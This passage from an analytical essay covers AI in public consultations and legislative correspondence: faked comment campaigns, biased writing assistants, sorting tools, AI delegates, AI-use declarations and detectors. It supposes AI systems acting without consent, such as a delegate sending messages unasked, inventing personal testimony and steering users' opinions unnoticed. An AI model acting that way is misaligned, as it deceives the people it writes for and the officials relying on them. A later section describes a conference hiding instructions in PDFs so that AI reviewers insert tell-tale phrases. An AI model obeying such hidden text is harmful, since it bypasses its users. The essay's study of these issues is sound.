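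AI help affects these four things differently. The council can look up the boiler's age, so it doesn't matter whether a chatbot spotted the problem in the council's own papers. Only someone who knows the father can say how he exercises, and a chatbot that added "three times a week" would be inventing testimony. The argument about the estimate is equally good whoever thought of it.

A resident who reads an AI-written message, agrees with it and sends it has still told the council what they want, just as a minister can announce a decision in a civil servant's words. AI can help people who write poor English to take part. But an AI-written message may be weaker evidence of how much the resident cares, because they may have spent ten seconds on it rather than an evening. A message from an invented resident exercises nobody's right to take part, and it makes real residents harder to hear.

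A council therefore has much less reason than a court to insist on a person's own words. It mainly needs to know that the person exists, chose to send the message and supplied any personal facts in it.

### Comment campaigns with and without AI

People faked public comments on a huge scale before language models could write them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021) reported that the FCC received more than 22 million comments, and that the New York attorney general later found nearly 18 million of them were fake.

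Both sides of the debate were responsible for fake comments. About 8.5 million supported repeal. Large internet providers had paid "lead generators" more than $4 million to collect support, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), though investigators found no evidence that the providers directly knew about the fraud. The investigation also found half a million fake letters to Congress, according to CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021). One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments opposing repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

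These campaigns were easy to spot because they reused the same text, but a language model can word every comment differently. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner note in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total.

In June 2025 the board of California's South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against proposed rules to phase out gas appliances, Canary Media reported. More than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech. The agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the message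 or did not know about it. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that advocates had asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, and that CiviClick faced similar allegations over gas projects in North Carolina.

Planning Magazine describes the emails as "ultimately swaying" the board. They may have swayed the 7–5 vote, but sincere objections to the cost of new appliances could also explain it. The three denials show that some of the 20,000 messages were false, but not how many. A platform can also use AI to write messages for people who really oppose a rule, which is very different from using their names without permission.

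Contacting a random sample of senders was nonetheless a good idea. It checks whether they really sent the messages, which is what the agency most needs to know, and it works however the messages are worded. A low response rate would make the result hard to interpret, since people who never sent a message may ignore an email asking whether they did.

An attempt to interfere in a British public consultation required no writing. The health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping as fraudulent, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Almost all the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four out of five valid respondents supported them. If the department had counted every response, support would have appeared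 to be at most one in five.

News coverage called the senders AI bots, but Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers. A rule about AI-written prose would therefore not have stopped this campaign. The study could not verify the department's classification or find out who was responsible. The department ignored the flagged responses, and the ban went ahead.

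### What a count can show

How strongly a message supports the claim that its sender holds a view depends on a ratio:

strength of evidence = chance of receiving the message if the person holds the view ÷ chance of receiving it if they don't

If software sends an objection in the name of everyone on a mailing list, those who agree with it and those who don't are equally likely to have one sent, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Even twenty thousand such messages, however well written, are no evidence of what the people named think.

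Even honest comments are a poor measure of public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. American law recognises this to some extent. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The Act puts more weight on the substance of distinct arguments. One resident who knows about the boiler should be able to change the estimate, even if 5,000 others have never thought about it.

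Comment counts still attract attention from reporters and politicians. On regulations.gov, the US government's main website for comments, anyone could add up to 999,999 people to the displayed total by filling in one box, until the agency that runs the site removed it on 4 September 2026. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a land management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the true number was just over 164,000.

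The number of genuine comments is growing too. Marcum and Paine found that the site's published comments on proposed rules rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, mostly because a small number of proposals drew enormous campaigns. Much of the later period came before capable chatbots, so AI can't explain most of the increase. According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, began looking in April 2026 for consultants on how agencies process comments. It asked for outside views in October.

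If the council wants to know how many residents would keep the pool, it should survey a random sample. It can then read the comments for facts and arguments that the survey would miss.

### Form letters

Charities, unions and companies have long given their supporters letters to sign. A strict rule that people must use their own words would exclude these letters, along with petitions, although nobody is misled when 5,000 people sign the same text. A council that receives it learns that 5,000 people agreed with the text and has one argument to answer.

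An AI platform can turn that letter into 5,000 differently worded versions. They all make the same argument, but it looks as if 5,000 people thought of it independently and cared enough to write it out. The council also has to work harder to find that it has only one argument to answer. Copying the letter openly is therefore more honest, and a rule requiring people to use their own words would encourage campaigns to disguise the copying.

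A platform could usefully ask each supporter how closing the pool would affect them and put the answer in the letter. The answer would have to come from the supporter. If the software makes up a grandmother with arthritis to add variety, it has fabricated testimony, and the signatory's agreement with the general message should not excuse that.

### Letters that legislators answer

In a 2020 field experiment, Kreps and Kriner tested whether politicians could tell AI-written letters from human ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave these letters as examples to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply.

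The response rates differed by just 2% overall. They were almost identical on gun control and health. On education, the AI letters had a slightly higher response rate, but the difference was not significant. Legislators answered fewer of the AI letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but the gap was only 4%.

The experiment shows that GPT-3, quite a weak model, could imitate constituent letters well enough to get replies from legislators. It made mistakes that a current model rarely would, such as "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." A reply doesn't prove that a legislator believed a letter or would vote differently because of it. The comparison also doesn't measure how well legislators recognise real constituents, since students wrote the human letters for the experiment.

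Kreps and Kriner argue that letters to legislators used to carry weight because they took effort to write, and that legislators may now have to rely more on polls and town meetings. That makes sense for measuring opinion, but legislators still have good reason to read letters, because some ask for help. If a constituent writes that her benefit payments have stopped, a caseworker can check the problem, and her request is just as genuine if a chatbot worded it.

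Legislators also use AI to reply to constituents. One British MP, photographed on a train while using ChatGPT to refine a reply to a constituent, wrote in PoliticsHome that almost all the public comments about it had been positive. In later research, Kreps and Maurice Jakesch showed people several replies to a constituent's query. Some were written by a person with AI help and others by AI with or without close human oversight, alongside an ordinary human reply or a generic one for comparison. According to the summary in the GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, AI increased trust by making replies more personal and responsive.

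Being better than boilerplate is a low standard for a legislator's reply to a constituent, and a personal tone can mislead. "I was moved by your story" is a claim about the legislator's feelings, and it is false if the legislator never saw the letter. But the constituent can hold the legislator to a promise to contact the benefits office, whoever wrote it.

### Evidence and speeches in Parliament

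According to Dolan and Hill, the House of Lords asks people who send written evidence to its committees to state whether they used AI. This is milder than the declaration proposed for English witnesses of fact, which only lets them deny using it. The difference makes sense because committee evidence usually mixes several kinds of text. A nurse's submission on hospital staffing might describe a night shift, interpret national figures and recommend a new law. A committee has much more reason to worry about AI in the account of the night shift than in the recommendation, so it would help if the nurse said which parts AI had worked on.

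Members' own speeches have caused more argument. In December 2022 the Conservative MP Luke Evans gave an openly AI-written speech in the Commons, and another MP, Kevin Brennan, then admitted that AI had written a large part of his, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Tory MP reads out AI-generated speech in Commons 'first'*. By 2025 MPs faced accusations of using AI to write speeches. The former minister Tom Tugendhat complained of hearing "ChatGPT generated press releases" from Labour MPs and cited the phrase "I rise to speak", according to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*.

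PoliticsHome counted that phrase 601 times in the Commons and Lords in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same part of 2024. The 2024 figure is a poor baseline because Parliament stopped sitting for several weeks for a general election, but the 2025 count is still more than two and a half times the 227 uses in the same part of 2023. This suggests a lot of AI drafting, although the election also brought in hundreds of new MPs, who may have copied one another. The phrase can't show that any particular speech was drafted with AI, because members used it long before ChatGPT.

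Ministers and presidents have used speechwriters for generations. Theodore Sorensen helped write many of John F. Kennedy's best-known speeches, and listeners still took them as Kennedy's commitments. An MP who reads out a speech written by a chatbot is committed to it in the same way.

The better objection to AI-written speeches is that a member reading out a speech written the night before, by a chatbot or anybody else, can't answer what the previous speaker has just said. The Commons has a long-standing convention against reading out prepared speeches for much this reason, though members often ignore it. Enforcing the convention would improve debates more than a rule about AI, and it would apply equally to members who use chatbots and those who use researchers.

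A rule against using AI in parliamentary speeches would need exceptions for members with disabilities. The PoliticsHome opinion piece *AI has given me back my voice* (2026) says AI could transform parliamentary democracy. If a member chooses the words and software only speaks them aloud, the speech is still the member's own.

### Whether a writing assistant changes the writer's opinion

So far the argument has assumed that people know what they think and use AI to express it. Some experiments put this in doubt.

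In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side. Independent judges found that its suggestions affected the opinions in the posts. In a survey afterwards, the assisted writers' own stated opinions had also moved towards the assistant's side.

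*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two larger experiments on several political topics, with 2,582 people in total. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people didn't notice that it was biased. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text shifted opinions less, so writing with the suggestions seems to add to the effect. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

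The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose, so the results don't show how much an ordinary chatbot changes people's views. Surveys taken right after writing also can't show whether the change lasts. There is also nothing wrong with changing one's mind. A resident who asks a chatbot about the pool and learns that repairs would mean closing two libraries may have good reason to support closing the pool.

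But the people in these experiments were mostly unaware of the bias and had not asked for advice. If thousands of residents use the same assistant and it slightly favours saving money, the council will receive thousands of sincere messages that lean the same way. Each resident will have read and agreed with their message, so checking that the residents are real will not reveal the bias.

The council could reduce this risk by putting a simple question, such as whether to keep the pool open, before the comment box. Residents who opened an assistant only to fill in the box would already have answered the question. This resembles the advice to experts and judges to write down a provisional view first. This order wouldn't help residents who had discussed the pool with a chatbot the week before, and researchers would need to test whether it works.

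### AI that sorts the responses

Governments receive more responses to public consultations than officials can easily read, and several have started using AI to help process them. The British government's tool, Consult, uses a language model to read the answers to an open question and suggest common themes. Officials correct the themes, the model assigns each answer to one or more of them, and officials can check the assignments.

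The Scottish government first used Consult in 2025, on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The British government compared Consult's sorting with officials' own and reported an average F-score (precision and recall combined) of 0.76. It concluded that the disagreements made a negligible difference to which themes ranked highest. In a later trial on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

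As with document review, officials can sample the tool's work for errors. They also disagree with one another, so 0.76 does not mean that the tool was wrong about a quarter of the time. The ranking of themes is less reassuring because it shows what many people mentioned, and the most useful comment may be one that nobody else made. If the tool correctly files the note about the boiler under "cost" with 300 complaints about council tax, the council may still miss the note and buy a boiler it doesn't need.

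A different objection is that people deserve a human reader even if the software makes no mistakes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that consults people invites them to influence its decision.
2. People can influence a decision only by reaching someone who has a say in it.
3. Sorting software has no say in it.
4. So a response that only software has read has not received what the invitation promised.

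The claim about the invitation has support in law. English courts require public bodies to take responses into account "conscientiously", and American agencies must answer significant comments. The second step is weak, because a response can influence a decision through a summary. Councillors have always relied on officials to tell them what residents said, and no minister would have read all 50,000 letters about water. A tired official who skims 400 responses a day may also miss more than the software does.

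The objection is still strong for some responses. The resident whose father had a stroke has described a hardship, partly in the hope that someone will care about it. If that response is reduced to part of "Accessibility: 212 mentions", officials receive the information, but nobody has understood what the closure would mean for the father. An official can easily read every response to a small consultation. In a large one, officials could read a random sample from each theme and every response that was hard for the software to classify, and the decision-makers could read some responses in full.

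Some agencies also use AI later in the process, to help write the rules themselves. Former US officials have warned that courts may overturn such rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. An agency has to show that it considered the important objections, which will be difficult if software summarised them and drafted the answers, and no official can explain why the agency rejected one.

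### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

AI can try to find a statement that people with different opinions will accept, instead of sorting their opinions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built for this. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher known for his work on public reasoning.

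Suppose five residents disagree about the pool. Each privately writes a paragraph. A language model drafts several possible group statements from the five paragraphs, and a second model predicts how each resident would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the residents the top statements. The residents criticise the winner, the first model writes revised versions, and the residents choose between them.

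In trials with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points by the end of the process. The revised statements incorporated dissenters' criticisms while still reflecting the majority's position. Results were similar in an online assembly with a demographically representative sample of people in Britain.

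The preference for the machine was modest, since 50% would have meant no preference. The human mediators were recruited participants, so the trials don't show that the machine would do better than a professional. But the machine can write for hundreds of groups at once, and few towns can afford enough mediators to do that.

The conflict resolution specialist Melanie Garson told the Guardian that a minority might be too small to influence the statement yet suffer most from the result. She also noted that participants miss the chance to develop empathy by explaining their feelings to one another. Both criticisms apply to the pool. Four residents who rarely swim may be happy with "The council should explore affordable alternatives", which is no use to the fifth, whose father can't travel. If the five had met, the others might have heard about the father and changed their minds. The system also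 doesn't check facts, so everyone could accept a statement that both boilers need replacing even if that isn't true.

None of the residents writes the final statement, but that is true of most joint statements, and each resident can reject it. The process becomes misleading if the council presents the statement as what residents concluded together, because they never had a discussion. Publishing the original paragraphs and the criticisms beside the statement would let councillors see what it left out.

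### AI delegates

Some people would go further and let software take part on citizens' behalf. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed in 2018 that each citizen could have a digital representative, which would learn their preferences and vote directly on laws. Busy people could then influence hundreds of decisions that they now leave to politicians.

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested whether language models could predict people's policy choices. They used people's choices among policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of each person's choices predicted the rest with 69% to 76% accuracy, which was better than assuming that people always agree with their preferred candidate. The predictions were more accurate for liberal and college-educated people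 than for others.

Newer models may well do better, but unequal accuracy would be a serious problem even if the average were high. Suppose 55% of a town wants to keep the pool. The delegates of these residents vote correctly 65% of the time, and the delegates of everyone else do so 85% of the time. Then

average accuracy = 0.55 × 65% + 0.45 × 85% ≈ 74%

votes to keep the pool = 0.55 × 65% + 0.45 × 15% = 42.5%.

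The pool closes against most residents' wishes, although about three-quarters of the delegates voted as their residents wanted. If each delegate had been 74% accurate, the pool would have stayed open with about 52% of the vote.

Perfectly predicting what a resident would say today would not be enough to justify letting an AI delegate speak or vote for them. The resident might change their mind after hearing about another family's experience. Voters also have a right to make the decision themselves, much as the parties to a lawsuit have a right to a judge's own decision.

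Supporters can fairly reply that democracies already allow delegation. Citizens elect representatives to vote on laws that the citizens themselves have never heard of, and British voters who can't get to a polling station can appoint a proxy. But voters can remove a representative, and a proxy is a person who can face prosecution for misusing the vote. British law also limits each proxy to four voters. A single company's model could act for millions of voters, and one change to it could change all their votes on the same day.

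Delegates that only speak are less dangerous, as long as the people they speak for approve what they say. A delegate could tell the resident, "The council votes on the pool on Thursday. You mentioned that your father swims there. Do you want to comment?" It could then find the boiler's age in the council's papers and draft a message for the resident to change, send or delete. If it sent the message without asking, the message would be a prediction of the resident's view, and the council should not count it as the resident's comment.

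## Declarations, detection and records of how a text was made

A rule that a text must be a person's own is of limited use if nobody can tell when someone has broken it. If a resident's AI delegate sent the council a message without asking the resident, the council would probably never find out. A judge has the same problem with a witness statement, because a chatbot can write one that sounds as if it came from an honest neighbour.

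A court, journal or council can ask writers to declare their use of AI. It can also run detection software on the text, require records of how it was written, or question the supposed author. Declarations take the least work, but they depend on writers telling the truth.

### How often scientists declare AI use

The best evidence on whether people declare AI use comes from science, where many journals have required declarations since 2023. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, which nearly always required a declaration. But of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) declared AI help with writing. The declaration rate was rising, but in early 2025 the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the share of papers with a declaration. AI use also grew about as fast at journals with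 a policy as at those without.

The 40-to-1 gap probably overstates the dishonesty. He and Bu's method estimates AI text across large groups of papers and can't distinguish drafting from polishing, which some journals let authors leave undeclared. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) used a sample with more subscription articles and found declarations in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. Of the 98 articles with declarations, 79 came from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate statement about AI. Many authors apparently declare AI use when a publisher gives them an obvious place to do it.

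Computer scientists declare AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found declarations in 64% of the papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. ICLR says it will reject papers that use AI extensively without declaring it. But few authors may declare AI use even when all of them are asked. The JAMA Network's medical journals ask every author, and *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that only 2.7% of 82,829 submissions declared any use, although the rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% in under two years. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) detected AI text in 23% of abstracts submitted to ten cancer journals in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*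 (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than a quarter of authors declared their use, although the publisher required it.

A high rate of declaration can also be misleading. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same declaration, word for word, in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions, and a detector classified it as AI-written. About 97% of ICLR's declarations mentioned editing, which the researchers they surveyed thought authors rarely needed to declare. Only 2% mentioned generating artificial data, which the same researchers thought most needed declaring. This may be because editing is much more common, but readers still learn little from most of these declarations about where the data came from.

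### How detectors and watermarks work

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so some detectors measure how predictable each word in a text is and how much that predictability varies. Human writing tends to be less predictable and to vary more. But someone writing in a second language may use common words and simple sentences, which can make their text look machine-generated.

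Other detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI writing to learn whatever features separate the two. Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the software flags a text. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed AI text.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, while an AI detector has no such evidence. An accused writer therefore has nothing specific to rebut.

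A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company adds as its model writes. In one well-known design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at every step, and the model favours one group, called green. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words. A 200-word text without the watermark should contain about 100 green words, and fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more. Finding a watermark is therefore much stronger evidence than a detector's score.

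A watermark is present only if the AI company adds it. People who run a downloaded model on their own computer can leave it out, and heavy rewording destroys it, so a text without a watermark may still come from AI. Even when a witness statement has a watermark, all the facts in it may have come from the witness.

### Error rates in recent tests

Three tests from 2026 show how much a detector's accuracy depends on the text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on writing from before ChatGPT and on passages by three AI models. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had AI rewrite 642 published abstracts to improve the prose. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT. (Jeong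 works for the company.)

| Text | Test | What the detectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing by established authors | Epoch AI | Pangram and GPTZero flagged 0 of 495 passages; Originality.ai flagged 4% |
| AI writing from a short prompt | Epoch AI | Missed 0% to 1% |
| AI imitating a particular author | Epoch AI | Missed 10% to 18% |
| Human abstracts that AI rewrote | Karr and colleagues | Pangram flagged 64% to 80%; GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% |
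| AI-written or AI-rewritten abstracts after software disguised them | Karr and colleagues | Pangram and GPTZero each flagged 4% or fewer |
| Human writing by non-native speakers | Park and colleagues | Flagged 0% to 100%, depending on the detector |

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text written without AI. Finding no false flags in 495 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, but larger tests are also encouraging. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 older web pages, but it missed 29% of AI text in languages other than English.

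Free detectors can be very inaccurate. In 2023, one detector flagged nearly 98% of a set of English test essays by Chinese students as AI-written, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). Park and colleagues found that the problem persists in downloadable tools, though they didn't test commercial products. False alarms also depend on how people interpret the results. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI.

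Chicago Booth reports that three commercial detectors also became less accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words, and the resident's message about the pool has 28 words.

The hardest cases are texts that a person wrote and AI edited. A detector may correctly flag AI wording in such a text even though the author broke no rule. Karr and colleagues' results also suggest that an honest scientist who uses AI to improve an abstract is more likely to get caught than a cheat who disguises a wholly AI-written one. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports better results, with a detector that flagged at least 90% of AI-written peer reviews and at most 3% of reviews that AI had only polished. That detector treats polished text as a separate category, and the edits may also have been lighter. But a court couldn't rely on it to enforce the own-words rule, because the rule forbids AI from rephrasing a witness's words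 and the detector rarely flags text that AI has only polished.

### What a flag means for one statement

Even a fairly accurate detector can accuse many innocent people if few people use AI. Suppose a court receives 1,000 witness statements, of which AI wrote 50. A detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. Then

correct flags = 50 × 90% = 45

false alarms = 950 × 2% = 19

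share of flags that are correct = 45 ÷ (45 + 19) ≈ 70%.

Nearly a third of the flagged witnesses have done nothing wrong. If AI had written only 10 of the statements, the detector would flag 9 of them correctly and raise about 20 false alarms. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag only one person in either case. But a court would need to know that this rate applied to witness statements, which solicitors often draft in formal language, and tests on blogs and abstracts can't establish that.

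So a flag could justify asking a witness how they wrote the statement, but not excluding it. The same detector is far better at estimating how much AI text there is overall, because anyone who knows its error rates can correct for them. It flagged 6.4% of the 1,000 statements, and

estimated AI share = (6.4% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 5%,

which is the true figure. A court could use such an estimate to find out whether a rule was working without accusing anybody.

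### How a conference caught its reviewers

Some reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning had explicitly agreed to use no AI. To accuse particular people of breaking this agreement, the organisers used a hidden instruction instead of an ordinary detector, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes. They put the instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, where AI could read it but people couldn't see it. It told the AI to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

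The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of all the conference's reviews, by 506 people who had promised not to use AI. A person checked each one. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review. By comparison, a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 200 of every 10,000 honest reviews. The conference removed the flagged reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers, which must also have hurt co-authors who had broken no promise.

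The trap caught only careless reviewers, who gave the whole PDF to a chatbot and copied its answer. It was public knowledge for most of the review period, and anyone who looked for the hidden text could remove it. The Transmitter (2026) quotes the critic Atito calling hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that won't fix peer review's larger problems. That is true, but a rule with some enforcement seems better than a ban with none. When the cancer journals banned AI in peer review in late 2023, Evanko and Di Natale's count of AI-written reviews fell from 46 to 34 and then started rising again.

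Courts can't easily detect AI use by hiding instructions in a document, because a witness doesn't write in response to a document the court has prepared. A council could hide instructions in a consultation paper, but a blind resident's screen reader might read them aloud, and the method would mostly detect people who were allowed to use AI.

### The price of an honest declaration

People may also avoid declaring AI use because others trust them less when they do. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants trusted someone less after learning that the person had relied on AI, apparently because people expect human effort in writing and thinking. Schilke and Reimann's paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports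 that this happened whether the declaration was voluntary or compulsory.

They also found that trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use. Suppose a declaration lowers trust in an expert by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. An expert who cares only about trust will then stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. Declarations therefore work better when courts or journals have another way to find out about AI use.

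Other studies mostly agree. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes similar losses of trust in news, but both gains and losses in advertising. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI label did not change people's trust in a text but made them think its writer less qualified. In the paper's main experiment, by contrast, Mohapatra and Pruthi report that readers of research summaries without a declaration speculated about whether AI had written them, and that a declaration increased trust.

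These findings may be compatible. A declaration can damage trust if readers had assumed that a person did all the work, and restore it if they already suspected AI. As AI becomes more common, not declaring its use may look worse. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the loss of trust from declaring AI use will last.

### Whether declarations are worth requiring

Supporters of declarations mainly argue that readers need to know who or what did the work before they can examine it properly. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites Resnik and Hosseini's view that failing to disclose AI use can distort the scientific record by hiding who performed parts of the research. The other main argument is deterrence, since a witness who quietly uses a chatbot might excuse it as a misunderstanding, but one who signs a false declaration has lied to the court.

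Critics reply that people who honestly declare AI use are penalised for it, while those who lie face no penalty unless they are caught. They also expect declarations to become less informative as AI becomes part of ordinary software, a difficulty the Civil Justice Council recognised for lawyers' documents. If word processors automatically rephrase sentences, almost everyone will have to declare AI use, and courts will learn nothing from the declarations.

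The first criticism is a good reason not to rely on declarations alone. The second applies mainly to broad questions such as "Did you use AI?" Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, objects that yes-or-no declarations treat minor language help the same as interpretation of the data, and proposes separating uses by risk. Alex Glynn, a data scientist quoted in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, raises the opposite concern, that exempting "light editing" leaves authors to decide what counts as light. Questions about particular actions, such as whether a chatbot reworded any sentences, would help with both problems.

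Declarations can also benefit honest writers. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that because authors make a declaration in advance, it can serve as evidence if a detector later overestimates their use of AI. They also warn that declaring translation help may reveal that an author isn't a native speaker, and suggest hiding that part from reviewers.

### Matching the check to the writer

Karr and colleagues advise institutions to look at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation instead of relying on a detector's score. Typing logs provide more detail by recording each keystroke, deletion and pasted passage. A 600-word passage pasted all at once is a reason to ask where it came from. But someone can retype a chatbot's answer, and an honest writer may paste text from scanned handwritten notes. A log also exposes everything the writer typed and then deleted, which may include advice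 from a lawyer.

For a witness, the most useful records are an early recording of the interview and, if the witness talked to a chatbot, the full exchange, as *R v FGD* showed. If a conversation is in dispute, a judge can also ask the witness to describe it aloud instead of relying on the written version. Rehearsal can defeat this test, and an honest witness may hesitate because of nerves or forgotten details, so hesitation shouldn't count as proof of AI use. A detector is least useful here because it can't tell a solicitor's wording from the witness's or show whether a memory has changed.

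An expert's declaration, backed by saved prompts and calculations, should also cover any results the expert chose not to use. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) describes an editors' panel at which Glickman observed that trying several models and choosing one output can affect the statistical conclusions. If the surveyor used five programs to assess the stained ceiling and reported only the result of 14 months, the other side needs the other four results. Cross-examination can then test whether the surveyor understands the reasoning, as it did in *Matter of Weber*, when Charles Ranson couldn't explain the Copilot check.

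A scientific author's most important records are the data and code. A journal can use a detector to decide which papers to examine more closely, then ask the authors for an early draft or an explanation of a choice in the analysis. Routinely demanding typing logs would burden thousands of honest authors to police something most journals allow.

A member of the public who comments on the swimming pool should have to do the least. Few people would keep drafts of a 28-word message, so the council should question the senders instead, as the Californian air quality agency did. It could phone a random sample, plus anyone who gives personal facts that could change the decision.
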